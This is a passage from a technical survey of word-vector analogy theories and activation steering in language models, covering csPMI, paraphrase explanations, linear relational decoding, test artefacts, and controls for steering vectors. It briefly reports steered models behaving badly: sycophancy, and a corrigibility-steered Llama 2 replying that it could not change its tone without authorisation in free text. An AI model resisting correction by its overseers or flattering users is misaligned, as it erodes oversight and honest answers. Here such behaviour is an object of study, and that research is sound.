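Under idealised conditions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so csPMI has to be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman". The theorem also requires the four words to lie in one plane. (Even this leaves a gap, since a crossed quadrilateral in a plane can have opposite sides that are equal but not parallel. The conditions are necessary, but not quite sufficient.)

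If the theory is right, relations whose pairs differ widely in csPMI should have low accuracy. Across 14 categories of the Google set, the correlation between accuracy and the variance of csPMI was −0.70. Countries and capitals had a variance of 0.345 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while countries and currencies had a variance of 4.008 and an accuracy of 9.2%. Relations between these extremes follow the trend less closely. For example, cities and states had a higher variance than adjectives and adverbs but also a higher accuracy (74.4% against 50.0%). Currencies also occur with their countries far less often than capitals do, so rarity could explain both their high variance and their low accuracy.

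The Wikipedia experiment of Korchinski and colleagues is a bigger difficulty for the csPMI theory. According to the theory, the length of the offset from "king" to "queen" depends on how often those two words occur together, so deleting just those counts should make analogies work much less well. In the experiment, deleting them had very little effect. The theorem may still hold for vectors that fit the counts exactly, but it doesn't seem to explain why analogies work in real vectors.

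Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrase instead. In their sense, one set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to occur around both. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" then means that the set {woman, king} paraphrases {man, queen}: text that contains both "woman" and "king" has much the same surrounding words as text that contains both "man" and "queen". They show that

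queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

For each context word c, the paraphrase error is log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | woman, king) ], which the method then converts into the space of the word vectors. The dependence error reflects the statistical dependence between the words within each set, and is zero if this dependence is the same in both sets. The equation follows from definitions and the assumption that word vectors are roughly a linear compression of the PMI table. The testable claim is that the paraphrase error is small when analogies succeed.

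Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the paraphrase explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets they needed for BATS, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within a five-word window. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest, yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window had normal analogy scores. Where the error was defined, they ranked the true paraphrase against all pairs of the 10,000 most common words, about 100 million pairs. Its average rank was worse than one million in all but one BATS category.

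A rank of seven million out of 100 million is much better than chance, so the true sets do resemble each other somewhat. But an analogy succeeds only if the right word beats the whole vocabulary, and a resemblance this weak can't explain such success. The error was also about the same size for relations with very different accuracy. Counts of three words together may be unreliable in such a small corpus, but the theory still fails to explain vectors trained on that corpus, because no better counts were available in training.

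The condition on probability ratios doesn't depend on either theory, so none of this undermines it. Independent attributes are the most convincing reason so far for the ratios to match. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) proposes another explanation, that word2vec-style training, which pulls real pairs together and pushes random pairs apart, is enough to make offsets parallel. Parallel offsets can differ in length, so this result is weaker than a parallelogram, but it would be enough for steering, where the experimenter sets the length with the multiplier.

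### From an offset to a matrix

A relation that has no constant offset may still be simple in a broader sense. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated how a language model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the related object, such as the trumpet. Their formula, a linear relational embedding, is

o ≈ βWs + b.

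Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. W is a matrix that describes how small changes in s alter o, averaged over eight examples of the relation. b is a constant vector, and β is a number that corrects for W being too weak.

If βW leaves s unchanged, the formula just adds the constant b, which is an ordinary offset. Unlike an offset, a matrix can reverse a direction, so that applying it twice gives back the original vector, as a symmetric relation requires. It can also discard whatever distinguishes Chicago from Springfield and map both to Illinois.

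Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula gives the same first token as the model. The formula matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. A plain offset did worse than the formula on every type of relation. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although the model could name 69 of the executives.

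Relations from BATS allow a closer comparison with word vectors. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) turned them into prompts for GPT-J. On 14 grammatical relations, inflectional and derivational, the matrix and offset together reached 95% faithfulness, and the matrix alone reached 90%. On the other relations, the figures were 61% and 40%. The offset alone could not reproduce the grammatical relations, but it did better at linking things to their colours. In tests of Llama 7B in several languages, the offset alone reached 45% on that relation, the matrix alone 19%, and both together 70%.

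This looks like the reverse of the word-vector record, where inflection is what offsets do best. But a word offset starts and ends in the same space, whereas these maps run from a middle layer to the last one, and the model may encode the same word differently in the two. An offset would have to translate between the two codes as well as make the noun plural. Its failure therefore doesn't show that plurals lack a direction within one layer. (Xia and Kalita did not test gradable antonyms, which would have been a useful check on the symmetry argument.)

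In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) separated the constant from the part of the formula that depends on the country. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete formula for capitals named 12 of the 22 correctly. Combining the constant for capitals with the country-dependent part of the formula for largest cities again named 12 capitals, while the constant alone named none. So the constant determines which relation the model's answer follows, but the country's activation is needed to identify the city.

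In the same study, faithfulness on OLMo 3 7B ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capitals. Rohweder and colleagues could partly predict faithfulness without using the relation. They estimated what the model was ready to produce after a neutral phrase such as "France is known for", and checked how highly this ranked the model's own answer for the relation, whether or not it was correct. Across 28 relations this correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. Though only a correlation, this suggests that a relation is easy to decode when the model's answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. A steering vector is also a constant. If it works the same way, it can bring out something the model has already retrieved but can't supply what is missing, which would explain why Bas and Novak had little success steering towards Marie Curie.

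A linear map may still exist when the score here is low. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps on many more examples to predict the vectors that models use for output words. They found linear structure that Hernandez and colleagues had reported as lacking.

### The same condition for behaviours

None of these studies tested the independence condition on behaviours, so what follows is inference. It starts from the way a language model computes probabilities, which Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, write as

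p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens),

where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. Add a steering vector v to f(x), and the log-odds of token y against token z change by v · (g(y) − g(z)). The text x has dropped out. At the last layer, then, a fixed vector shifts the log-odds of any two tokens by the same amount in every context.

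This matches the first premise of the word-embedding theory, that dot products with an offset are logarithms of probability ratios. In a language model, that premise holds by construction, but only at the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that the formal version of the linear representation hypothesis is also restricted to the last layer.

The next premise is independence. For words, royalty had to change the surrounding words in the same way for men and women. Likewise, a behaviour must shift the model's output in the same way whatever the prompt is about. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a linear concept. Moving along the direction must make one attribute more likely without changing causally unrelated attributes, and a particular behaviour may not meet this requirement.

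The word theory also assumes that no further computation follows the addition, which is false for steering at a middle layer. In multiple-choice tests with randomised answer letters, like those of Tan and colleagues, a fixed vector added at the last layer would favour the same letter every time, so it would help on half of the questions and hurt equally on the other half. Steering at layer 13 can succeed because later layers can turn one constant signal into A on some questions and B on others. Independence therefore has to hold in whatever terms the model uses at the layer where one adds the vector, and these may differ from the terms of the output.

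The two impossibility proofs matter less for behaviours, because steering doesn't have to move each prompt to a particular partner. Many prompts can move towards refusal without ending at the same point.

A formal tone should come close to meeting the condition even at the last layer. It raises the odds of "do not" against "don't", and of "therefore" against "so", in a recipe as well as in a physics lecture. If the odds of "do not" against "don't" triple in every context, a single vector can produce that change. The match won't be perfect, since formality differs between a poem and a contract, but most of the effect is shared.

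Refusal also looks suited to a single offset, at least at the start of a reply. Refusals of very different requests can open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", and once the model has written them it can fill in the details itself. A constant vector doesn't determine which requests deserve a refusal, but adding it can still have a selective effect if the model already distinguishes them. With invented numbers, if the log-odds of refusing are −1 for a harmful request and −6 for a harmless one, a vector that adds 3 to both raises the chance of refusal from 27% to 88% for the harmful request, but only from 0.2% to 5% for the harmless one. A much larger multiple of the vector would make the model refuse both.

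Sycophancy is the hard case because the sycophantic answer depends on what the user believes. Sycophancy favours "yes" when the user thinks a claim is true and "no" when the user thinks it is false. At the last layer these shifts point in opposite directions, so they cancel when averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of user, much as synonym offsets do when the pairs come in arbitrary order. A constant direction is possible only at a layer where the model represents something like "agrees with the user" separately from yes and no. The Othello model similarly represented stones as its own or the opponent's instead of black or white.

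Some of what people call sycophancy resembles a tone. Praise such as "great idea" uses much the same words whatever the user has proposed. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 into praising an all-dessert diet, the vector may have added agreement, praise or both. To separate them, one could build one vector from prompts in which the user believes a true claim and another from prompts in which the user believes a false one, using the model's bare "yes" or "no" as the answer. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction at some layer, one direction can serve for agreement there. If they point in opposite directions, averaging them will remove the agreement the experimenter wants to steer.

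## Tests that can be passed without the offset

A high score on the standard analogy test is evidence of a constant offset only if a wrong offset would usually produce a wrong answer, and often it wouldn't. In the invented example, adding the offset (0, 0, 2) to France (1, 3, 0) gave Paris (1, 4, 2) rather than Madrid (2, 2, 2). But the test would also pick Paris without the offset, because Paris has a cosine similarity to France of 0.90 and Madrid has 0.73. It would pick Paris even if we subtracted the offset instead of adding it, by 0.52 to 0.31.

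### Linzen's baselines

Linzen measured how often this happens with real vectors, using the Google questions and three sets of skip-gram vectors. All three sets came from the same web and Wikipedia text and differed mainly in window size, which was two, five or ten words on each side. Linzen compared the standard analogy test with cruder methods that lack some or all of the information in the offset. The crudest, which Peterson and colleagues also tried, takes the nearest neighbour of the third word.

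For plurals, this nearest-neighbour method was right 70% of the time with the five-word window. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Rogers, Drozd and Li noted in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that adding the offset improved on the nearest neighbour by only about ten percentage points. So a high score for plurals may show little more than that the closest word to "banana" is "bananas". For superlatives (bad, worst), both of these crude methods did poorly, so the offset contributed substantially to the correct answers.

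The table gives accuracy over the whole Google set. The middle column is for a method that drops only the first word of the question and looks for the word most similar to the second and third.

| Window | Standard test | Without the first word | Third word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

Adding the offset beat both cruder methods in every category, so the vectors contain some regularity. But with the wider windows, using the third word alone achieves about two-fifths of the standard score. The two-word window provides the best evidence of consistent offsets, despite having the lowest standard score, because the cruder methods reproduce so little of that score.

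Linzen also reversed the questions. Going from Illinois to Chicago uses the same offset as going from Chicago to Illinois, with the sign changed, so a test of offsets alone should give the same score both ways. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for cities and states, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries. The first drop could be because many cities share a state, but that can't explain the second, since capitals and countries pair one to one. Across categories, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour score.

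When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the test almost always failed. The computed point was closest to the third word in 93% of cases and to the second word in another 5%. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", computed as king − man + woman, an unrestricted test would usually return "king".

### Why closeness dominates the score

Fournier and colleagues explained these results by splitting the analogy score into parts. Let b be the third word, o the offset from the first pair and x a candidate answer. The test compares x with the point b + o. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score is the dot product

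(b + o) · x = b · x + o · (x − b) + o · b.

The first term measures how close the candidate x is to the third word, b. If x is the right answer, this is the within-pair similarity. The second term measures how well the step from b to x matches the offset, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third term, o · b, is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.

In the invented example, the first term is 13 for Paris and 8 for Madrid, while the second is 4 for both. The offset favours neither city, so Paris wins because it was already closer to France. The effect is milder in real vectors. For word2vec on BATS, Fournier and colleagues found that within-pair similarity was the largest part of the score, and that the match between offsets was positive but almost always smaller.

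The formula also shows why an unrestricted test tends to return the third word. If all word vectors have length 1, the right answer b* beats b only when

o · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*).

If the offset from one word pair is added to "banana", the result is closer to "bananas" than to "banana" only when that offset is similar enough to the one between "banana" and "bananas". For offsets of equal length, the cosine between them must be more than 0.5. The average cosine for word2vec's inflectional relations is only about 0.3, which is far from random in 300 dimensions but too low to reach "bananas" unless "banana" is excluded as an answer.

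Rogers and colleagues suggested a different reason, that the offset is usually too small to move the point away from the third word. Fournier and colleagues attribute a similar view to Schluter (2018), but their own measurements count against it. Offsets are about as long as the word vectors, so adding one moves the point a long way, to a place with no words nearby, where the third word is the best of several poor matches.

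The next table shows how accuracy on BATS changes when the input words are allowed as answers. The first figure in each cell is for the standard test and the second is for the unrestricted one.

| Word vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% → 9.9% | 15.8% → 0.5% | 19.8% → 20.3% | 6.3% → 0.6% |
| GloVe | 64.5% → 22.4% | 16.7% → 2.2% | 28.1% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 0.8% |
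| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% → 1.9% | 35.9% → 24.8% | 1.4% → 5.0% | 0.3% → 1.1% |

Word2vec scores more than three times as high on inflection as on encyclopedic relations in the standard test, but only half as high in the unrestricted one. The ranking of relation types can therefore depend on whether the test excludes the three input words. GloVe's ranking stays the same, though its inflection score falls by about two-thirds. GPT-2's oddly high score on derivation mostly holds in the unrestricted test, so closeness between word vectors can't be the only explanation.

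Encyclopedic scores rise in two of the three rows, even though the test is harder. Rogers and colleagues point to a likely cause. The standard test excludes words in the question from the possible answers. This is fine for "blood is to red as snow is to what?", but it rules out the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", which is "white". They found this problem in BATS relations about colours, languages, animals' young and animals' homes. It probably lowers the standard scores for these relations, though it affects only some of the questions in each.

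The same rule can distort research on social bias. The query "Man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can never return "doctor", so the standard test rules out the unbiased answer. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) argued that the test is inadequate for studying bias.

### What a bad test leaves open

Rogers and colleagues sorted BATS questions by the similarity of the words in them and found that accuracy with GloVe and word2vec rose as the third word and the answer got closer. This could explain why derivational analogies are hard. "Man" and "woman" occur with many of the same verbs, but adding an ending that changes the part of speech, as in "happy" and "happiness", changes which words occur nearby. The two words' vectors are then further apart, which makes the test harder to pass even if the offset is regular.

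A relation between close words can therefore score well on the standard test without a consistent offset, while a relation between distant words can score badly despite having one. This is Fournier and colleagues' main objection to the critics, some of whom wrote as if a flawed test proved that the vectors contain no regularities. When Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly, Numberbatch had the most regular inflection of the six sets of vectors they compared, though its standard score on inflection was only 36.0%. Drozd's classifier also supports the objection, because it found many derived words that the standard test had missed.

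Closeness also carries some information. As Levy and Goldberg argued, if being a capital is the main difference between Paris and France, the two words ought to be similar in other respects. A test should give that similarity some weight, but not enough to decide the answer.

### Answer tokens in steering tests

A multiple-choice steering test can't be passed by returning the nearest word, but the result can depend more on the token the model has to answer with than on the behaviour. Tan and colleagues balanced their data between A and B and, where it applied, between Yes and No, but steering still worked better towards some tokens than others. Steering towards B was easier on questions about accepting a neutral change of goal, while steering towards A was easier on a set about the model's awareness of what it is. Yes tended to be easier than No, but neither A nor B was easier in general.

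This differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which is present with or without the vector and so disappears when one subtracts the unsteered result from the steered one. Tan and colleagues found a bias in the change itself, and neither balancing the data nor recalibrating the answers removes it. The answer tokens explain a large share of the variance between questions on some datasets and a small share on others.

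Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a vector changes the logit difference by +1.5 when the matching answer is B and by −0.5 when it is A. A vector that pushed by 0.5 towards the behaviour and by 1.0 towards the letter B would have these effects. Over a balanced set, the push towards B cancels, so the average effect is +0.5, which equals the push towards the behaviour. But the half of the examples whose matching answer is A are anti-steerable.

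Closeness raises the average score in word analogies, whereas a bias towards one token in a balanced test mostly leaves the average unchanged and makes steering look less reliable than it is. This bias could explain some of the anti-steerable examples that Braun and colleagues counted and the two clusters of effects that Tan's team saw on the questions about myopia, although neither study shows that it does.

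Llama and Qwen had very similar rankings of datasets by how well they steer on average, but their rankings by variance within each dataset had a correlation of only 0.465. This offers some indirect support for the idea that the average depends mainly on the dataset, while the spread also depends on features particular to each model, such as a bias towards certain tokens.

### From multiple choice to free text

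Tan and colleagues used multiple choice because it is easy to score, and cited earlier findings that multiple-choice results generally agree with free-text results. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give a counterexample. They added Panickssery's corrigibility vector to Llama 2 and asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When the prompt listed no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

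They then tested the vectors on 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite, and they measured how the vector changed the likelihood of each. The myopia vector slightly lowered the likelihood of short-sighted continuations and lowered that of far-sighted ones more. The corrigibility vector did much the same on the hardest cases. Both vectors would pass a test that measures only the difference in likelihood between the two continuations, although neither made the behaviour itself more likely.

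Free text can also make steering seem to have failed when it had an effect. With the myopia vector active and a prompt that described the speaker as far-sighted, the model chose to wait a year for a better car. But at the word that decided the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could easily have made the opposite choice.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared the two formats more systematically, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer and strength, limited the strength to protect the models' scores on three general benchmarks, and then applied the same settings to free text. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4.

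| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector made the models refuse less, but adding it did not make them refuse more. The hallucination vector made them invent more whether Raj added or subtracted it, much as Linzen could reach a plural by going either way from the singular. The same vector had moved the models the intended way in seven of eight tests on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so new subject matter was not the problem. The change of format seems to have caused the failure, although Raj did not check the ratings against human ones and a stronger vector might have done better.

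### Lenient judges and the prompting baseline

Scoring free text usually requires another language model as judge, and the judge can give credit for closeness, as the analogy test does. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether steered text expressed a concept. Their prompt counted any related word as enough, even in a sentence that made no sense. As they steered a small model more strongly towards "evil", the amount of text judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter prompt, with examples of sorrow and gloom that should not count, removed most of that rise.

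The team also tried other judges, and those that could reliably follow instructions gave similar curves. This is only partly reassuring, because judges given the same lenient instructions can all make the same mistake. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters, who agreed almost perfectly with one another. The judge scored 0.562 on a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance. Fan's judge did agree with human annotators, so not every judge has this problem, but each one needs to be checked separately.

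A lenient judge overrates weak steering mostly when the target concept has many near neighbours. "Evil" has many gloomy neighbours, while a formatting rule has almost none, so lenient judging may add to the advantage that abstract behaviours have in free text.

A steering score is also easier to interpret when compared with the score of a simpler method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and other simple baselines. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features and are a popular source of steering directions.

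Bas and Novak made a similar comparison of steering and prompting for individual behaviours, and found much larger gaps than the averages for each kind of behaviour suggest. Steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but for some specific identities, such as Marie Curie or a doctor, it raised scores by 40 to 60 points less.

Prompting is a good baseline for choosing a method, but it reveals less about whether a behaviour has a direction. A vector can represent the behaviour and still do worse than a prompt. It can also do better because the model has been trained to ignore such instructions, which is plausible for requests to make things up.

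### Controls for the direction

Testing whether the direction itself matters requires controls that keep everything else the same. Linzen's baselines suggest two of them, and the other two also address the concern that a test can be passed without the direction.

| Steering control | Counterpart in the word test | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | Nearest neighbour of the third word | Tan and colleagues; Pres and colleagues; Raj; Luo and colleagues |
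| Reversed vector | Opposite offset | Tan and colleagues; Raj; Luo and colleagues |
| Random vector of matched size | Offset between two random words | Raj; Luo and colleagues |
| Vector for another behaviour | Offset from another relation | Raj; Pres and colleagues |

Any measure based on a change in the logit difference already compares the model with and without the vector. It subtracts any tendency the model had before steering, so the most direct counterpart of Linzen's objection doesn't apply. Raw trait scores, like those of Bas and Novak, include that tendency.

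Raj compared real vectors with random vectors of equal length in 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones by about 0.1. The 0.1 average is less informative than it looks, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so helpful and harmful effects would tend to cancel even if each one were large. The better evidence is that in 96% of the combinations the real vector beat nearly all of the 20 random ones tested against it.

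Luo and colleagues instead set each vector's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Their main vector was meant to make Qwen3 14B stick to the truth when the user is wrong. Random vectors had 26.5% of its effect on average, so about a quarter of its apparent success required no particular direction. None of the 320 random vectors had as large an effect as the main vector. Reversing the main vector gave an effect almost as large in the opposite direction (−3.9 against +4.2), which a general disturbance could not do.

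Random vectors can also distort the measurement by reducing the behaviour being measured. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a linear probe to find a direction for steering events in stories written by the model OLMo. At the two highest steering strengths, a random vector reduced social events by 7 to 8 percentage points. Adding the probe's direction at those strengths still beat the random vector by 24 to 34 points, but the study used only one random vector.

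A direction can beat random vectors without being the only one that works. In Luo's experiment, vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the chosen direction had 73% of its effect. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high to each other, so the random control leaves a large range of directions untested. This result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the vectors with intermediate cosines came from several procedures.

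Another control uses a vector built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counts as showing the behaviour, which should remove any information about it. Raj's real vectors clearly beat the swapped ones in 72% of combinations, a lower share than against random vectors. In Luo's experiment, 4 of 320 swapped vectors did better than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. If the two answers in every example differ mainly along one shared line, random swaps change the average's size and sign but often leave it on that line, and rescaling then restores its strength. Failing to beat swapped vectors is therefore weak evidence that the original direction is wrong.

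Perhaps the most useful control for comparing behaviours is another behaviour's vector, because it is a real direction that the model uses. Raj tested every pair among seven behaviours at seven depths. The average effect of one behaviour's vector on another, ignoring sign, was at most 3.6 percentage points and usually between 0.6 and 1.6. Raj used a fixed strength instead of the best one for each behaviour, so the comparison with 12.4 is only rough. Pres and colleagues found that a sycophancy vector had almost no effect on the model's preference for true statements over false ones.

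None of these controls would catch a vector that changes a behaviour similar to the intended one. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using two scoring methods. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector made the model more accurate when the user was wrong, which is the result a normal evaluation would show. In three of them it also made the model less accurate when the user was right, so it had apparently made the model more likely to disagree with the user rather than more truthful.

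Qwen was the exception when the researchers scored complete answer choices. The results reversed when human raters judged free text. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and no less often when the user was right, while Qwen hardly changed.

### How much the tests explain

Flaws in the test explain a large part of the differences in score between word relations, including some of inflection's lead over the other relations. This explanation is weaker for steering on multiple-choice questions, because those tests already subtract the unsteered result and random vectors rarely do as well as real ones. When one behaviour responds much more than another on average, the difference is probably real for that model and set of questions.

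The choice of test matters more when one moves from an average to a single input, or from two options to free text. Bias towards certain tokens can make a usable direction look unreliable. Multiple choice tends to overstate control, since a vector only has to make one answer more likely than the other, even if both remain unlikely. Of Raj's three behaviours, hallucination and refusal would look more controllable than they are on multiple choice alone, while sycophancy would not. Three behaviours are too few to estimate how often multiple choice overstates control.

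In the datasets where steering backfires on half of the questions, a simple experiment could show whether the test or the direction is at fault. Researchers would ask every question twice, with the two answer letters swapped, and average the two effects before counting anti-steerable examples. Averaging cancels any constant push towards A or B. If the share of anti-steerable examples fell well below 50%, that would mean the direction works and a bias towards one letter had masked its effect. If the share stayed near 50%, the problem would be the vector, or treating those questions as examples of a single behaviour.

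## Shared direction between groups versus correct pairing

Offsets can be parallel without encoding a relation. Countries occur in similar contexts, so their vectors cluster in one region, and the vectors for capitals cluster in another. Any offset from a country to a capital then points in roughly the same direction, including the offset from France to Tokyo. Fournier and colleagues argue that vectors encode "capital of" only if the offsets of true pairs are more parallel than the offsets of mismatched pairs from the same two groups.

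In an invented example, France is at (1, 0, 0), Japan at (−1, 0, 0), Paris at (0, 1, 3) and Tokyo at (0, −1, 3). The true offsets from country to capital, (−1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 3), have a cosine of 0.64. If we swap the capitals, the offsets become (−1, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 3), and their cosine is also 0.64. These vectors distinguish capitals from countries but don't link any capital to its own country. If Paris were instead at (1, 0, 3) and Tokyo at (−1, 0, 3), both true offsets would be (0, 0, 3) and their cosine would be 1, while the cosine of the swapped offsets would be only 0.38.

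The average offset is always (0, 0, 3), whether or not we swap the capitals. Adding it to France gives (1, 0, 3), which was equally far from Paris and Tokyo before the move and is exactly Paris's position after it.

### Two scores for word offsets

Offset concentration measures how parallel the offsets of one relation are. With N word pairs, and each offset o_i scaled to length 1, it is the mean cosine over all pairs of offsets:

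concentration = sum of o_i · o_j over all i ≠ j, divided by N(N − 1).

Pairing consistency compares these cosines with a baseline. Fournier and colleagues keep the first word of each pair in a relation in place, shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains, and recompute the cosines. The score is the chance that a cosine between two true offsets exceeds a cosine between two shuffled ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. It is 1 if true offsets are always more parallel and 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference.

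The table gives their results for word2vec on BATS.

| | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, second words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
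| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Shuffling the encyclopedic pairs lowers their offset concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so about six-sevenths of it does not depend on which city belongs to which country or which sound to which animal. Taking the second words from a different encyclopedic relation raises it to 0.260, perhaps because the mismatched groups are further apart. The concentration is still 0.204 when only the first words are random and falls to zero only when both words are, so one tight group is enough to make offsets somewhat parallel.

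For inflection, by contrast, shuffling the pairs removes more than half of the offsets' concentration, and two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones 85% of the time. So the vectors encode the link between "student" and "students", though the standard test overstates how well.

Pairing consistency also ranks the relation types differently from the standard test. On the standard test, word2vec was slightly more accurate on encyclopedic relations than on derivational ones, but its pairing consistency is clearly higher on derivational relations. The other five sets of vectors also have higher pairing consistency on derivational relations, though for dict2vec the gap is tiny (0.630 against 0.628). Fournier and colleagues think some of the accuracy on encyclopedic relations came from the grouping of words, not from the relation. The score for each type is an average over ten relations,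 so a single encyclopedic relation, such as capitals, could still be well paired. Lexicographic relations stay close to chance in all six sets, between 0.508 and 0.552.

### An average cannot use the pairing

Shuffling the pairs behind a steering vector leaves it unchanged too, and the proof is short. Let a⁺_i and a⁻_i be the activations for the matching and opposite answers to question i, and let π be any reordering of the numbers 1 to N. If we pair question i's matching answer with the opposite answer to question π(i), the mean difference is

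(1/N) Σ (a⁺_i − a⁻_π(i)) = (1/N) Σ a⁺_i − (1/N) Σ a⁻_π(i) = (1/N) Σ a⁺_i − (1/N) Σ a⁻_i.

The last step holds because π changes only the order in which we add the same N vectors, so the result is the original steering vector, v. A difference of means therefore captures only the difference between the two groups, not how their members are paired.

The same fact explains what shuffling does to concentration. Suppose we predict every second word by adding the mean offset, d, to the first word. Then

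mean squared offset length = |d|² + mean squared prediction error.

Shuffling the pairs can't change the group difference d, so it can only change the error. If all the offsets in a set have about the same length, their concentration is roughly |d|² divided by their mean squared length, which is the share of the offsets that d accounts for. True pairs are therefore more parallel than shuffled ones to the extent that adding d brings a word closer to its own partner than to other members of the partner's group. This may be why Fournier and colleagues found higher pairing consistency in relations with higher within-pair similarity.

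The group difference may be enough to steer a behaviour. If the goal in the example were only to turn a country into some capital, adding (0, 0, 3) would work in either arrangement. Making a model refuse or write formally is a goal of this kind.

The drawback is that v also contains everything else that differs between the groups. If every matching answer were A, for example, v would include the difference between the letters, and rearranging the pairs could not remove it.

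Pairing still matters when the experimenter writes the examples. In Contrastive Activation Addition, each question appears in both groups, so its subject matter largely cancels. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of refusal that instead contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. These groups differ in topic as well as in whether the model should refuse, so the vector may reflect both differences.

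Some other methods do depend on the pairs, including one that takes the direction in which the paired differences vary most, known as their first principal component. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that this method would fail in the ideal case for steering, where every difference is the same vector, because the differences wouldn't vary at all. The difference of means would give exactly that vector.

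*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) introduces a method that pairs each activation from the positive examples with the most similar activation from the negative ones, so that subtraction removes their shared context. Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative one, so this pairing is not a reordering in the sense of the proof, and the average difference may not equal v.

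### Directional agreement and separability

If a steering vector contains only the difference between two groups, it should work best when that difference is large compared with the variation around it. Braun and colleagues tested two measures of this on their 36 datasets, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

Directional agreement is the mean cosine between v and the individual differences that went into it. Separability is about overlap instead. Draw a line through the two group means, and give each activation a the coordinate

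κ = 2 (a − m) · v / |v|²,

where m is the midpoint between the means. The mean of the opposite answers is then at −1 and the mean of the matching answers at +1. The discriminability index, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the distance between the means by the typical spread around them:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √( ½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)) ).

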